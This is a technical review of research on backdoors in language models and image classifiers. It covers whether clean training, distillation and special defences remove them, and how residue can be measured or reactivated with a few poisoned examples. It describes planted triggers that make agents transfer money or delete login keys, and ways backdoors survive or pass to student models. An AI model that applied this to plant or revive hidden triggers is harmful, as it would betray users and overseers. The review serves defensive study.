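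They then built a defence that pushes the weights of the final layers as far as possible from their starting values while keeping the clean loss low. For the blended picture, ASR was 0.2% after this defence and 96.1% after plain fine-tuning.

If this account is right, a flatter valley should protect the backdoor, since H is smaller there. Wei and colleagues tested this by training backdoors to sit in flatter valleys. For the patch, ASR after plain fine-tuning was 1.5% without flattening, and rose to 26%, 33% and 71% as they increased the setting that controls flatness. But the warping trigger stayed near 20%, and the blended picture ended between 72% and 83%, below its result without flattening. So flatness can protect a backdoor, but it doesn't explain why the blended picture survived so well without flattening.

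### Adapters that stay too small

Luong and Chen explain why clean training with LoRA adapters removes so little. The two-by-two model shows that a rank-one change can be enough to overcome a backdoor, although people often blame the adapter's low rank. Clean training in that model makes such a change by adding 3 to "text → sensible". On a triggered input, the poisoned model scores "gibberish" 2 points above "sensible", so multiplying the change by anything above two thirds overcomes the backdoor. If the clean task had required a sensible score of only 3, the adapter would have added 1, and the multiplier would have to be more than 2.

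For a linear classifier, Luong and Chen prove that the right answer beats the attacker's whenever the scale of the adapter exceeds

s* = [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weights and of the adapter. ρ_bd measures how firmly the original model favours the attacker's answer on triggered inputs, ρ_cl how much the adapter favours the right answer on clean inputs, and ρ_tr how much the trigger can alter the adapter's contribution. The result requires ρ_cl to be larger than ρ_tr. A scale above the threshold guarantees that the trigger fails, but the trigger may also fail at a lower scale.

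In their BERT and RoBERTa text classifiers, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre. They suggest the adapters had little to learn because the poisoned models already did the new tasks fairly well. One poisoned model classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before any clean training. A model with few errors on clean data produces small clean gradients, whatever their direction. This could also explain why repeating old examples barely affected the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' agent, while training on new ones nearly removed it.

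Two interventions support the point about size. Multiplying a trained LLaMA adapter by small factors left ASR unchanged, while larger factors lowered it sharply, though a factor of 128 also harmed clean accuracy. Luong and Chen also randomly disabled some of the original weights during training, so the adapter had to learn more of the task itself. This reduced ASR on film reviews from 100% to 23% for the trigger "mn" and to 13% for a trigger sentence. Keeping the adapter orthogonal to the original weights, which should lower ρ_tr, reduced ASR only to 77% and 98%. The evidence that the adapter's size matters is therefore stronger than the evidence about its direction.

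### When clean inputs carry the backdoor

When clean data contains the trigger feature, training on it weakens a backdoor only if the labels are correct. In distillation, the labels are the outputs of an existing model, the teacher, which a new model, the student, learns to copy. If the teacher has a backdoor, its outputs may be wrong on clean inputs that happen to contain the trigger feature.

In the single-weight model, the student starts with a trigger weight of 0 and the teacher has a trigger weight of w. If clean inputs contain the trigger feature at size a, the student's weight moves towards w at rate ηa², the same rate at which correct labels would shrink a backdoored model's weight. With a = 0.1 and η = 0.01, it gets halfway in about 7,000 steps. If a is zero, the student never learns the backdoor.

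Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, exploited this in image classifiers. They looked for a pattern that recurs in ordinary photographs, either in a small corner patch or in the broad variations of light and colour across the image. They gave the 3% to 5% of training images that contained the pattern the attacker's label and left the images themselves unchanged. To trigger the backdoor, they inserted the same pattern into other images.

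After distillation on unmodified images, the students had an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% to 99%. Four backdoors with artificial triggers had an ASR of at least 96% in the teachers but below 1% in the students. These students started without a backdoor, so clean data didn't erase anything from them. The artificial triggers never appeared in their training images.

Lee and colleagues also distilled on 50 classes of images, with and without the attacker's target class. ASR was at least 95% when the target class was included and zero when it was not, so the clean data has to include examples of that class for the backdoor to pass to the student.

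Fine-tuning the backdoored teachers on a small set of correctly labelled images had less consistent effects. The backdoor based on light and colour kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8% in a larger network but only 3% in a smaller one, which also lost much of its ordinary accuracy. Clean training can correct a backdoor that overlaps with clean data, but a short fine-tune may not be enough.

### Strings, phrases and concepts

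If backdoors fade faster the more the clean data overlaps with their triggers, and the clean labels are correct, a backdoor triggered by a rare string should last longest. One triggered by an ordinary phrase should fade faster, because clean text contains similar wording. One triggered by a broad concept, such as politics, should fade fastest if the clean data often touches on that concept and shows normal behaviour. But in customer-service dialogues that never mention politics, the concept is as rare as an odd string, so the backdoor should also last. Distillation should reverse the order, with backdoors triggered by rare strings disappearing and those triggered by common concepts passing to the student model.

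The backdoor-region account gives no such ranking because it depends on the shape of the loss around the weights. Luong and Chen's threshold doesn't give one either, because it depends on how much the trigger alters the adapter's contribution, and that change could help or hurt the backdoor.

The table compares the first two kinds of trigger, using results from Luong and Chen's experiments. It shows ASR for the string "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" after clean training of all the weights.

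| Model and clean data | Rare string (%) | Sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 77.6 | 68.2 |
| BERT, customer reviews | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| RoBERTa, customer reviews | 46.1 | 20.3 |
| LLaMA, film reviews | 33.7 | 14.2 |
| LLaMA, customer reviews | 99.6 | 90.2 |

The sentence trigger faded more than "mn" in all six cases, as the overlap account predicts. On a grammar task, whose examples have little in common with a remark about a film, both triggers kept an ASR of at least 98% in every model. Luong and Chen report only that each backdoor began above 95%, so the sentence trigger might also have been weaker from the start. The choice of model and data mattered more than the kind of trigger, with results for "mn" alone ranging from 14% to nearly 100%.

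Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments suggest the opposite, since the backdoor triggered by a rare string weakened more than the one triggered by a file path containing an ordinary word, but they tested the two triggers on different requests. The best evidence on broad concepts comes from image classifiers. None of these studies compares a string backdoor with a concept backdoor after the same clean training in a language model.

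### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can make a backdoor stronger when it is mixed in with the poison rather than added afterwards. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users or for no named user, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

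Extra training time wasn't the cause, since training for the same number of steps on the poisoned examples alone produced no German. The effect also appeared without a teacher model. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 of a handwritten-digit classifier's training images, all of digits from 0 to 4, and labelled them 7. The trained network classified 10% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 61%.

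Their explanation is that poisons alone leave the model unable to tell whether the trigger or the task calls for the behaviour. Training favours the task, because its features are larger and need a smaller change in the weights. Clean examples of the same task rule that out, which leaves the trigger. In a simple regression model of this process, the fraction of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

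L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)],

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data from the same task. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisons alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76.

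The theoretical model correctly implies that unrelated clean data should do little. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to zero. But the theory leaves out the optimizer, which matters a great deal. A second language model, Gemma, also learned the German backdoor with the usual optimizer, AdamW, but never with plain gradient descent. Most of the evidence comes from two small language models trained with LoRA adapters.

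Clarke and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean data from the start, so their results are consistent with experiments in which later clean training weakened a backdoor. The results may also help explain why carefully planted backdoors last. Zhan and colleagues' matched pairs, for example, tie the malicious command to the trigger alone. Later clean training does little to correct a backdoor tied to a feature that clean data rarely contains. Clarke and colleagues did not test whether matching clean examples would still strengthen the backdoor if they came only after the last poisoned example.

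## Testing for what remains after the trigger stops working

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero doesn't show whether clean training erased the backdoor or left part of it in place. To find out, a tester can look more closely at the model's outputs, compare its activations with those of other models, or retrain it on a few poisoned examples and see how quickly the backdoor returns. Looking at outputs requires only being able to run the model. Comparing activations requires its weights and usually those of related models, while retraining requires the model's weights and some poisoned examples. All the tests below assume that the tester knows the trigger.

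### Recognising the trigger without acting on it

An attack succeeds only if the backdoored model detects the trigger and then does what the attacker wants. Attack success rate (ASR) measures only how often the whole attack succeeds, so it can fall to zero in a model that still detects the trigger.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to announce when it detects a trigger. For example, when the agent's instructions say the user is in Reykjavik, it writes "Magic location detected!" and then carries out the attack, such as transferring money or deleting a folder of login keys. The recognition rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the agent makes this announcement. If this rate is high and the attack success rate (ASR) is near zero, the agent still recognises the trigger but no longer carries out the attack.

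The training that followed assumed a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's backdoor. This defender plants another backdoor, with a different trigger and action, and then trains the agent to stop acting on it, hoping that the attacker's backdoor will disappear too. Because the defender plants a backdoor, this training was not purely clean.

Planting the defender's backdoor was often enough to disable the attacker's. According to the paper's summary, this step erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments, but that percentage covers only the 100 experiments in which the defender's backdoor was successfully installed. Among those 100, the original backdoor disappeared in 56, still worked in 15 and partly survived in 10. In the remaining 19, the agent still recognised the original trigger on at least half of the triggered inputs but almost never carried out the original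 attack.

The researchers call these 19 cases rerouting, because the attacker's trigger can now set off the defender's action. But it did so on at least half of the triggered inputs in only eight cases. In nine of the 19, the two triggers were of different types, such as a location and a language, and the median rate of the defender's action was zero. At least five of those nine agents therefore detected the attacker's trigger but almost never carried out either action.

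The researchers then removed the defender's backdoor in one of two ways. They trained some agents to just do the user's task when the trigger appeared, and others to announce the trigger, decline the malicious action and then do the task. Three agents that learned to decline still recognised the trigger every time but no longer acted on it. Training can therefore stop an agent acting on a trigger without stopping it recognising the trigger, but this result doesn't show that ordinary clean training tends to do so, because the training examples here explicitly demonstrated recognising the trigger and declining to act on it.

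Removing the defender's backdoor also left the attacker's ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. These runs disproportionately include cases where the attacker's backdoor had already weakened, so the result probably overstates the effect of the last step.

A recognition test can give a false alarm when two triggers share an announcement. All the language triggers used "Language trigger detected!", so an agent that first learned a French trigger and then an Arabic one might announce French text because of the Arabic training. Ten of the 19 rerouting cases involved triggers of the same type. Giving the defender's training to an agent that never had the attacker's backdoor would show how often these false alarms happen. The test can also miss a connection that still works, because in some agents the announcement disappeared but the attacker's trigger still set off the defender's action.

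Real attackers have no reason to make a model's output reveal its trigger, so a tester would normally have to look in the activations for signs that the model recognizes the trigger. The researchers tried this with J-lens, a method that lists the tokens each layer's activations push the model towards. In one agent, the trigger was a range of internet addresses. After the defender's treatment, the agent's output was normal again, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten tokens at some intermediate layers.

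This is weak evidence of residue. Before the treatment, such words were also prominent when the agent saw a harmless address, so they don't show that it recognises the trigger specifically. The researchers also calibrated the lens on the data they had used to plant and remove the backdoors, which may have favoured those words. Applying the lens to an agent that was never poisoned would help to rule this out.

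### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, introduced a score for how much a cleaned image classifier still resembles its backdoored version when it processes images with the trigger. They call it the backdoor existence coefficient. The calculation needs the backdoored model A, the cleaned model D, a never-poisoned model C and a set of triggered images. It has three steps:

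1. In each layer of A, find the neurons whose activations change most when the trigger appears. Record the activations of the neurons with the same numbers in all three models.
2. Measure how similar the activations of D and C are to those of A, using centred kernel alignment. This method checks whether images that produce similar activations in one model also do so in another. It gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.
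3. Rescale the similarity in each layer so that C scores 0 and A scores 1, then average over the N layers:

coefficient = (1/N) Σ (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA).

S_DA is the similarity between D and A, S_CA is the similarity between C and A, and S_AA is always 1. If S_DA is 0.8 and S_CA is 0.4 in some layer, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67. The result can be negative if D resembles A less than C does.

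Zhu, Liang and Wu tested classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor after applying six special defences. The coefficient stayed high in many of the classifiers even when ASR was close to zero. Average ASR was 2.1% after SAU, which trains the model on images altered to cause errors, and 2.4% after FST, which resets the layers nearest the output and retrains the model. But the coefficient was relatively low after SAU and notably high after FST. Resetting the output layers can stop the backdoor neurons from affecting the answer while leaving those neurons largely unchanged.

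A high coefficient may be a false alarm, because D was trained starting from A and a separately trained C was not. Networks with a shared history tend to have similar activations for reasons unrelated to any backdoor. Matching neurons by number adds to the problem, because neuron 40 in D began as neuron 40 in A, but neuron 40 in a separately trained network could have an entirely different function. Both effects can make S_CA too low and therefore the coefficient too high. Repeating the calculation on images without the trigger would be one check. If the coefficient were still high, it would be at least partly measuring shared history.

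Residue of this kind is a security risk because outsiders can sometimes reactivate a dormant backdoor without changing the model's weights. For most of the backdoors Zhu, Liang and Wu tested, reactivation succeeded more often in models with higher coefficients. However, the same attempts succeeded on average 62% of the time on models that had never been poisoned, compared with 79% on defended ones. A successful reactivation therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has residue.

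### The Cross Activation Shift Distance

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) studied how removing one backdoor affects others in the same language model. The study used six models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. Each model had eight backdoors, which switched its output to French or German, made the text positive or negative, put it in upper or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The Gaperon models already had the two language backdoors from pretraining, and the researchers planted the rest with 50 steps of continued pretraining.

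The removal method was to train the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained the backdoor's trigger, followed by the normal continuation. Removing one backdoor often disabled others. In the larger Llama model, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also disabled the French one, but removing the BOB backdoor barely affected it. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to disable by removing others. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the language backdoors from the original pretraining, so removing a backdoor from one training stage can weaken those from another.

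The decontamination experiments had a similar result in agents with two to four backdoors planted together. When the researchers removed one backdoor whose trigger they knew, ASR fell below 5% for 52 of the 60 other backdoors they measured across the experiments.

To explain why some removals affect other backdoors and some do not, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance. It measures whether two removals changed the same parts of the model by similar amounts. For every attention head and every MLP, the other main component of these models, they compare activations before and after a removal on text that ends with the trigger of interest. They reduce the change in each component to one number and average it over many texts. If removal i changes component ℓ by dᵢ(ℓ) on average and removal j changes it by dⱼ(ℓ), then

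distance = Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|,

with the sum taken over all components.

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0 on text with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 on the same text, its distance from the French removal is 0.2. If removing the BOB backdoor changes them by 0, 0 and 0.3, its distance is 0.8. We would expect the German removal to be more likely than the BOB removal to disable the French trigger.

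The real models mostly followed this pattern. In the larger Llama model, every removal that disabled the French trigger ended at a distance below 300. ASR tended to stay high as the distance shrank, then fall sharply below a certain distance. That distance varied between backdoors and models, so 300 is not a general threshold.

The table shows the rank correlation between distance and ASR, which is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a higher ASR. The last column leaves out backdoors that the researchers flagged as weakly learned, and the Gaperon models' BOB backdoor, whose ASR never changed.

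| Model | All backdoors pooled | Range for individual backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.88 | 0.54 to 0.88 |
| Llama 8B | 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.98 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 0.95 | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.98 |
| Gaperon 1B | 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.87 |
| Gaperon 8B | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.88 |

These correlations are less impressive than they look. Every removal starts with a working trigger and an unchanged model, which is far from the reference. A successful removal will probably end closer to the reference, so some correlation is almost inevitable. The points also come from successive steps of the same training runs, so they are not independent. The correlations depend on how each component's change is measured. When Bouger and colleagues used straight-line distance instead of the angle between the old and new activations, the pooled correlation for the larger Qwen model fell from 0.90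 to 0.73.

The distance compares ways of removing a backdoor and doesn't directly measure what is left. A large distance doesn't prove that the backdoor is still there, because training may have disabled it by a different route from the reference removal. A small distance can also mislead, because the calculation measures how far each component moved but not in which direction. Two removals could have a distance of zero even if they changed every component in opposite ways.

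Another limitation is that all eight triggers were sequences of three uncommon words, so removing one backdoor may have taught the model to ignore such sequences in general. When the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor still weakened the French one.

They also ran a control with 20 steps of training on web text that contained no triggers. ASR did not change, so ordinary forgetting can't explain why removing one backdoor disabled others. But the control's learning rate times its number of steps, a crude limit on how far the weights can move, was about 250 times smaller than in Zhan and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning, so the control is weak evidence about the effect of longer clean training.

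### Retraining on a few poisons

A tester who can change the weights can try to restore the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, using image classifiers that had passed the ordinary trigger test after special defences. In their main experiment, 5% of the original 50,000 training images were poisoned. After applying a defence, they retrained the classifier for five passes over 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned, depending on the trigger.

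One comparison was a never-poisoned classifier given the same retraining. Another was the backdoored classifier after "exact purification", which cleans it using images with the real trigger and the correct labels. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for one network, averaged over four triggers.

| Classifier | ASR before retraining (%) | ASR after retraining (%) | Range after retraining (%) |
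|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 to 8.1 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.4 to 4.9 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 | 54.9 to 100 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 | 94.0 to 100 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 | 72.2 to 100 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 | 85.5 to 100 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 | 68.6 to 100 |
| PAM | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 to 8.3 |

All eight classifiers looked safe before the retraining if judged by attack success rate (ASR) alone. Afterwards, the backdoor worked most of the time in five of the six defended classifiers. The exception was the classifier defended with PAM, which Min and colleagues designed to pass this test.

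Four of the defences that failed (ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST) use only clean images, so they somewhat resemble clean continuation training. But each adds something that ordinary training lacks, such as removing neurons, training against altered images or seeking a flat region of the loss.

The backdoor did not always return. In a larger network, one of the four triggers reached an ASR of only 18% after FT-SAM and retraining. When the original data contained 1% poisoned samples instead of 5%, one classifier treated with ANP had an ASR of 0.8% even after retraining. A defence can therefore remove one backdoor thoroughly but leave part of another.

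Min and colleagues also looked for residue without retraining, by mixing the weights of the backdoored classifier, W₀, and the cleaned one, W₁, as (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁. As t fell below 0.5, ASR in most defended classifiers rose above 20%. After exact purification, ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. They conclude that most defences leave the classifier too close to the backdoored model, so retraining easily undoes them. This test requires the backdoored weights, but no poisons beyond the triggered images used to measure ASR.

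Image classifiers are a limited guide to language models, and later researchers have tried relearning on LoRA adapters after projecting out suspect directions.

### What the control has to share

A backdoor's fast return during retraining is evidence of residue only if a never-poisoned model learns the same backdoor more slowly. The two-by-two model from the first section illustrates this comparison. After poisoning and clean training, the model gives a triggered input scores of 3 for sensible text and 2 for gibberish. A control model that had only clean training gives scores of 5 and 0. Suppose we retrain both on the original poison, where the target scores are 0 and 2, with a learning rate of 0.1. Gibberish gets the higher score after two steps in the cleaned model and after six in the control.

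The starting model, with scores of 2 and 0, needs only four steps. If we used it as the control, we would underestimate the residue, because part of the cleaned model's resistance comes from the clean task. The control should therefore have the same clean training as the model under test.

The number of poisons also has to be small enough that they don't teach the backdoor to a clean model. Min and colleagues used five for the patch trigger because ten would have substantially raised ASR in a never-poisoned classifier too. With ten poisons and no control, a tester could mistake a newly learned backdoor for an old one. Measuring ASR at several points during retraining, and with several numbers of poisons, is safer than choosing a single setting. The tester could then report how many steps or poisons each model needs to reach an ASR of 50%.

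Min and colleagues did not apply the defences to their never-poisoned classifier, so their comparison does not show whether a defence itself might make a model quicker to learn any backdoor. FST, for example, resets the output layer, which could make new associations easier to form. Applying each defence to a never-poisoned classifier would test this. A tester could also retrain the cleaned model on a new trigger. If the model learned the new trigger as fast as the old one, the speed would reflect a general weakness rather than a remnant of the original backdoor.

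A model can also resist relearning a backdoor even if parts of the backdoor remain. Exact purification teaches the model the right answer to the trigger, so the backdoor may return slowly because the model learned a strong correction.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the relearning test with ten triggers and newer defences. Cleaning with the real trigger again did well, with an average ASR of 10% after retraining. But for one trigger that looks like a reflection on the image, ASR returned to 70.8%. Cleaning may have left part of this backdoor in place, or the backdoor may be easy for any model to learn. Retraining a never-poisoned classifier on the same trigger would settle the question.

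Their results for PAM also conflict with the earlier ones. Both groups tested the patch trigger with 10% poisons in the original data and five in the retraining data, using the same kind of network and dataset. After PAM and retraining, Min and colleagues found an ASR of 1.5%, while Zhu, Wei and colleagues found 58.1%. The proportion of clean images may explain the difference. Min and colleagues mixed their five poisons into a set of 1,000 images, while Zhu, Wei and colleagues describe adding clean images equal to 0.02% of the training data, which is ten images. That would make a third of their retraining images poisons, compared with 0.5% in the earlier test.

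### Residue and present danger

The test measures how much the residue reduces an attacker's work, not whether the model is dangerous now. Even if the backdoor returns quickly, its trigger doesn't work until someone retrains the model on poisoned examples, and a person who can do that could also plant a backdoor in a never-poisoned model by using more of them.

Residue matters more if the owner plans to train the model further, because a trigger can start working again without any new poisons, as it did in the pirate-trained Llama model. An owner who has found residue should therefore retest the original trigger after every later round of training.

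### Few tests have followed ordinary clean training

The treatment before each test limits how far its results apply to a model that has simply had more clean training.

| Test | Models | Treatment before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition rate | Agents based on one 8-billion-parameter model | Planting another backdoor and, in some runs, removing it |
| Backdoor existence coefficient | Image classifiers | Special defences |
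| Cross Activation Shift Distance | Six language models | Training on a known trigger followed by normal text |
| Weight mixing and relearning | Image classifiers | Special defences |

Zhu, Liang and Wu tested plain clean fine-tuning in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The average attack success rate over four backdoors fell from 93% to 57%, and deliberate reactivation brought it back to 92%. Because the original triggers still worked more than half the time after fine-tuning, this result provides little evidence about triggers that have stopped working. The clean control by Bouger and colleagues has the same limitation, because none of its triggers stopped working.

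Souly and colleagues have run part of a more useful experiment on Llama. They found that 20 poisoned examples planted a backdoor when they came before the harmless instructions but not when they came after. The missing step is to take the model whose backdoor those instructions disabled and retrain it on another 20 poisoned examples. If the backdoor came back, residue of the original backdoor would be the most likely explanation, because 20 poisoned examples had failed to plant one in a model trained only on harmless instructions.

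## Whether what remains lies in a few fragile directions of the weights

In the two-by-two model from the first section, the whole backdoor lies along one weight direction, and a small change along it can switch the backdoor off or back on. Three groups have looked for something similar in real models by finding a few directions that seem to carry a backdoor and removing them. This usually stops the trigger from working, but it doesn't always remove the residue. There is very little evidence on what clean training does to those directions.

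### Two claims and a measure for each

The idea that a backdoor lies in a few fragile directions of the weights involves two separate claims. The first is that removing those directions stops the trigger from working. The second is that a small step along those directions restores the trigger in a model where it has stopped working.

For the first claim, let θ be the backdoored weights and U a small set of directions. Write ASR(θ − U) for the attack success rate after removing the part of the weight difference that lies along U, and ASR(θ − R) for the average rate after removing equally many random directions. Then

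removal score = [ASR(θ − R) − ASR(θ − U)] / ASR(θ).

A score of 1 means that removing U stops the trigger completely and removing random directions has no effect. A score of 0 means that removing U is no more effective than removing random directions.

For the second claim, let ε be the length of the shortest step along U that raises a cleaned model's ASR to 50%. Let ε₀ be the same length for a never-poisoned model that had the same clean training. Then

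restoration score = ε₀ / ε.

In the two-by-two model, the control needs a step five times as long as the cleaned model, so the restoration score is 5. A score near 1 would mean that the directions produce the backdoor just as easily in a model that never had it. Random steps of length ε are again a useful check.

Neither score is standard. Published results give the numbers for the first, but only clues about the second.

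### One direction per matrix stops the trigger

Fu and Gao planted backdoors in LoRA adapters, mostly for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained the main adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned examples. The trigger is a code comment that makes the model recommend a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The adapter changes 168 weight matrices. Its rank is 8, so it can change each matrix's output along at most eight directions.

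To find the directions that respond to the trigger, they ran 12 instructions through the model with and without each of six short suffixes, including the trigger. For each matrix, the trigger difference is

δ(x, t) = BA z(x + t) − BA z(x),

where x is an instruction, t is a suffix and z is the average input that reaches the matrix. This is the change that the suffix causes in the adapter's output. The 72 differences form the rows of a new matrix, from which Fu and Gao subtract the average row. The trigger-difference energy is the sum of the squares of the remaining entries. It equals the sum of the squared singular values, so removing the k largest directions leaves a share of

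(σ²ₖ₊₁ + … + σ²₈) / (σ²₁ + … + σ²₈).

Because of the subtraction, the energy measures how much the response varies across instructions and suffixes. A response that was identical in all 72 cases would have no energy, even if it set off the backdoor.

Fu and Gao then projected out the largest direction, u₁, by replacing each matrix's B with (I − u₁u₁ᵀ)B. ASR fell from 60.4% to zero on the same 12 instructions, each tested with 20 suffixes, most of which only resemble the trigger. On 50 new instructions, it fell from 70.3% to zero. The edit took about five seconds and required no training. Each matrix needed its own direction, since using one direction for all matrices with the same output size left ASR at 24.2%. Editing only the last third of the layers also reduced ASR to zero, but editing only the first third raised it to 68.8%.

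The removal score for this edit depends heavily on the random directions used for comparison. When Fu and Gao removed random directions from the full output space, which has 896 dimensions in many of the matrices, ASR rose to 72.9%, which puts the score above 1, at 1.2. A random direction in such a large space barely overlaps with the eight that the adapter uses, so removing it changes almost nothing. When they instead deleted two of the adapter's eight internal channels at random, ASR fell to 5.4% and the score was only 0.09, even though this shrank the weights less than the targeted edit did. Damaging the adapter easily breaks this backdoor, whether or not the damage targets the trigger-difference directions.

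The direction they removed is also not specific to the trigger. They got the same result when they replaced the six suffixes with polite phrases such as "thank you". Their explanation is that B stretches any difference in its input towards its own largest singular direction, so almost any suffix reveals roughly the same direction. When they applied the edit to a never-poisoned adapter that had learned to give short answers, its average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, about three quarters of the way back to the original model's 141. The removed direction therefore also carries much of the adapter's ordinary learning.

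Some backdoors don't depend on one direction per matrix. In Spark-X2.6-4B, the exact trigger still worked every time after the edit, and Fu and Gao had to shrink the whole adapter to 30% of its size to stop it. They conclude that the backdoor in this model is spread over all eight directions. In the smaller Qwen model, a trigger based on double negatives still worked 54.2% of the time after the edit.

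### What it takes to keep the backdoor from returning

Fu and Gao next ran a relearning test to try to restore the backdoor. They merged the edited adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one pass, ASR was 100% in the edited model and 0% in a never-poisoned base model trained on the same examples. The average loss during that pass was 0.40 in the edited model and 2.27 in the base model, so the edited model started much closer to the backdoor.

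A second pass brought the base model to 100% as well, so with the residue, an attacker needed one fewer pass through five examples, a clear but small difference.

They then removed more of the adapter in rounds, each time projecting out one more output direction from B and one more input direction from A. The table shows the results on 12 test prompts. The adapter's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which was 4.38 before any removal.

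| Rounds of removal | Trigger difference left (%) | Size of adapter | ASR after one pass (%) | ASR after two passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3 | 3.46 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 36.6 | 2.93 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 28.4 | 2.51 | 75 | 100 |
| 4 | 22.7 | 2.14 | 42 | 100 |
| 5 | 16.9 | 1.77 | 8 | 100 |
| 6 | 12.4 | 1.38 | 0 | 100 |

One round stopped the trigger, but it took six to remove the head start in relearning. Those six rounds removed six of at most eight output directions in each matrix, and about two thirds of B's size, so the residue lies in a few directions only because the adapter has few to begin with.

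Fu and Gao describe the second column as energy in some places and as a norm in others. If it is a norm, the energy is its square, and the table's 58%, 28%, 17% and 12% correspond to energies of 34%, 8%, 3% and 1.5%. The order of the rows is the same either way, but the meaning of their suggested threshold of about 20% depends on which quantity the column reports.

The middle rows are also uncertain because each ASR comes from only 12 prompts. Even zero successes in 12 is consistent with a true rate of up to 22%. Fu and Gao repeated some of the tests with 50 prompts and three random seeds. When they removed one direction from B, the backdoor again returned to 100% in one pass, and when they removed six directions in a single step, it stayed at zero. But after one round of removal from both A and B, the backdoor returned to only 48.7%, compared with 100% in the table. They may have used a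 different adapter in the larger test.

### Why the backdoor comes back

The toy adapter from the first section suggests one reason the backdoor returns so quickly. Projecting out the backdoor's output direction sets B to zero, but A still outputs 1 whenever the trigger is present. The gradient for B is the error in the scores times A's output, so the first poisoned example pushes B back towards its old value.

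Fu and Gao found some of this in the real adapter. When they continued training the edited adapter on poisons, on average 3.5% of the first gradient's energy lay along the erased direction. That is about 31 times the share expected for a random direction, but more than 96% of the energy still lay in other directions.

Merging the adapter leaves only the product BA, so an intact A can't explain the results in the table. When Fu and Gao set B to zero and kept A, the merged model relearned the backdoor no faster than the base model. The faster relearning in the main test must come from the part of BA that survived the edit.

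None of these tests gives a restoration score, because the retraining could change the weights in any direction. The weight-mixing test by Min and colleagues comes closer, because it moved cleaned classifiers along a single direction. However, the step was long, often about halfway back to the backdoored weights. Other researchers have trained language models to refuse harmful requests but comply after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples, so a very small update can be enough to make a model comply when someone has prepared it for that.

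### Size or direction

In the table, the adapter gets smaller as the trigger difference shrinks, so smaller weights alone could explain the slower return. Fu and Gao ran several controls to test this.

First, they added random noise to the poisoned adapter until its size was 10.09, the same as a never-poisoned adapter trained on 1,000 clean instructions. The noise was roughly twice as large as the original poisoned adapter. After one pass through the five poisons, ASR was 100% with the noisy adapter and 0% with the never-poisoned one, so adapter size alone does not determine ASR.

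Next, they shuffled or rotated the columns of the poisoned adapter's B, which kept its size at 4.38 but broke the link between the trigger and the outputs it had produced. After one pass, ASR was zero and the loss was close to the base model's. The edited adapter in the first row of the table is smaller, at 3.46, yet its backdoor came back at once.

Together, these results rule out size as the explanation, but they don't show that the trigger-difference directions in particular are responsible. The noise was added to an adapter that still had its backdoor, and rotating B scrambles everything the adapter has learned. A more specific control would remove six of the adapter's eight directions at random and repeat the relearning test.

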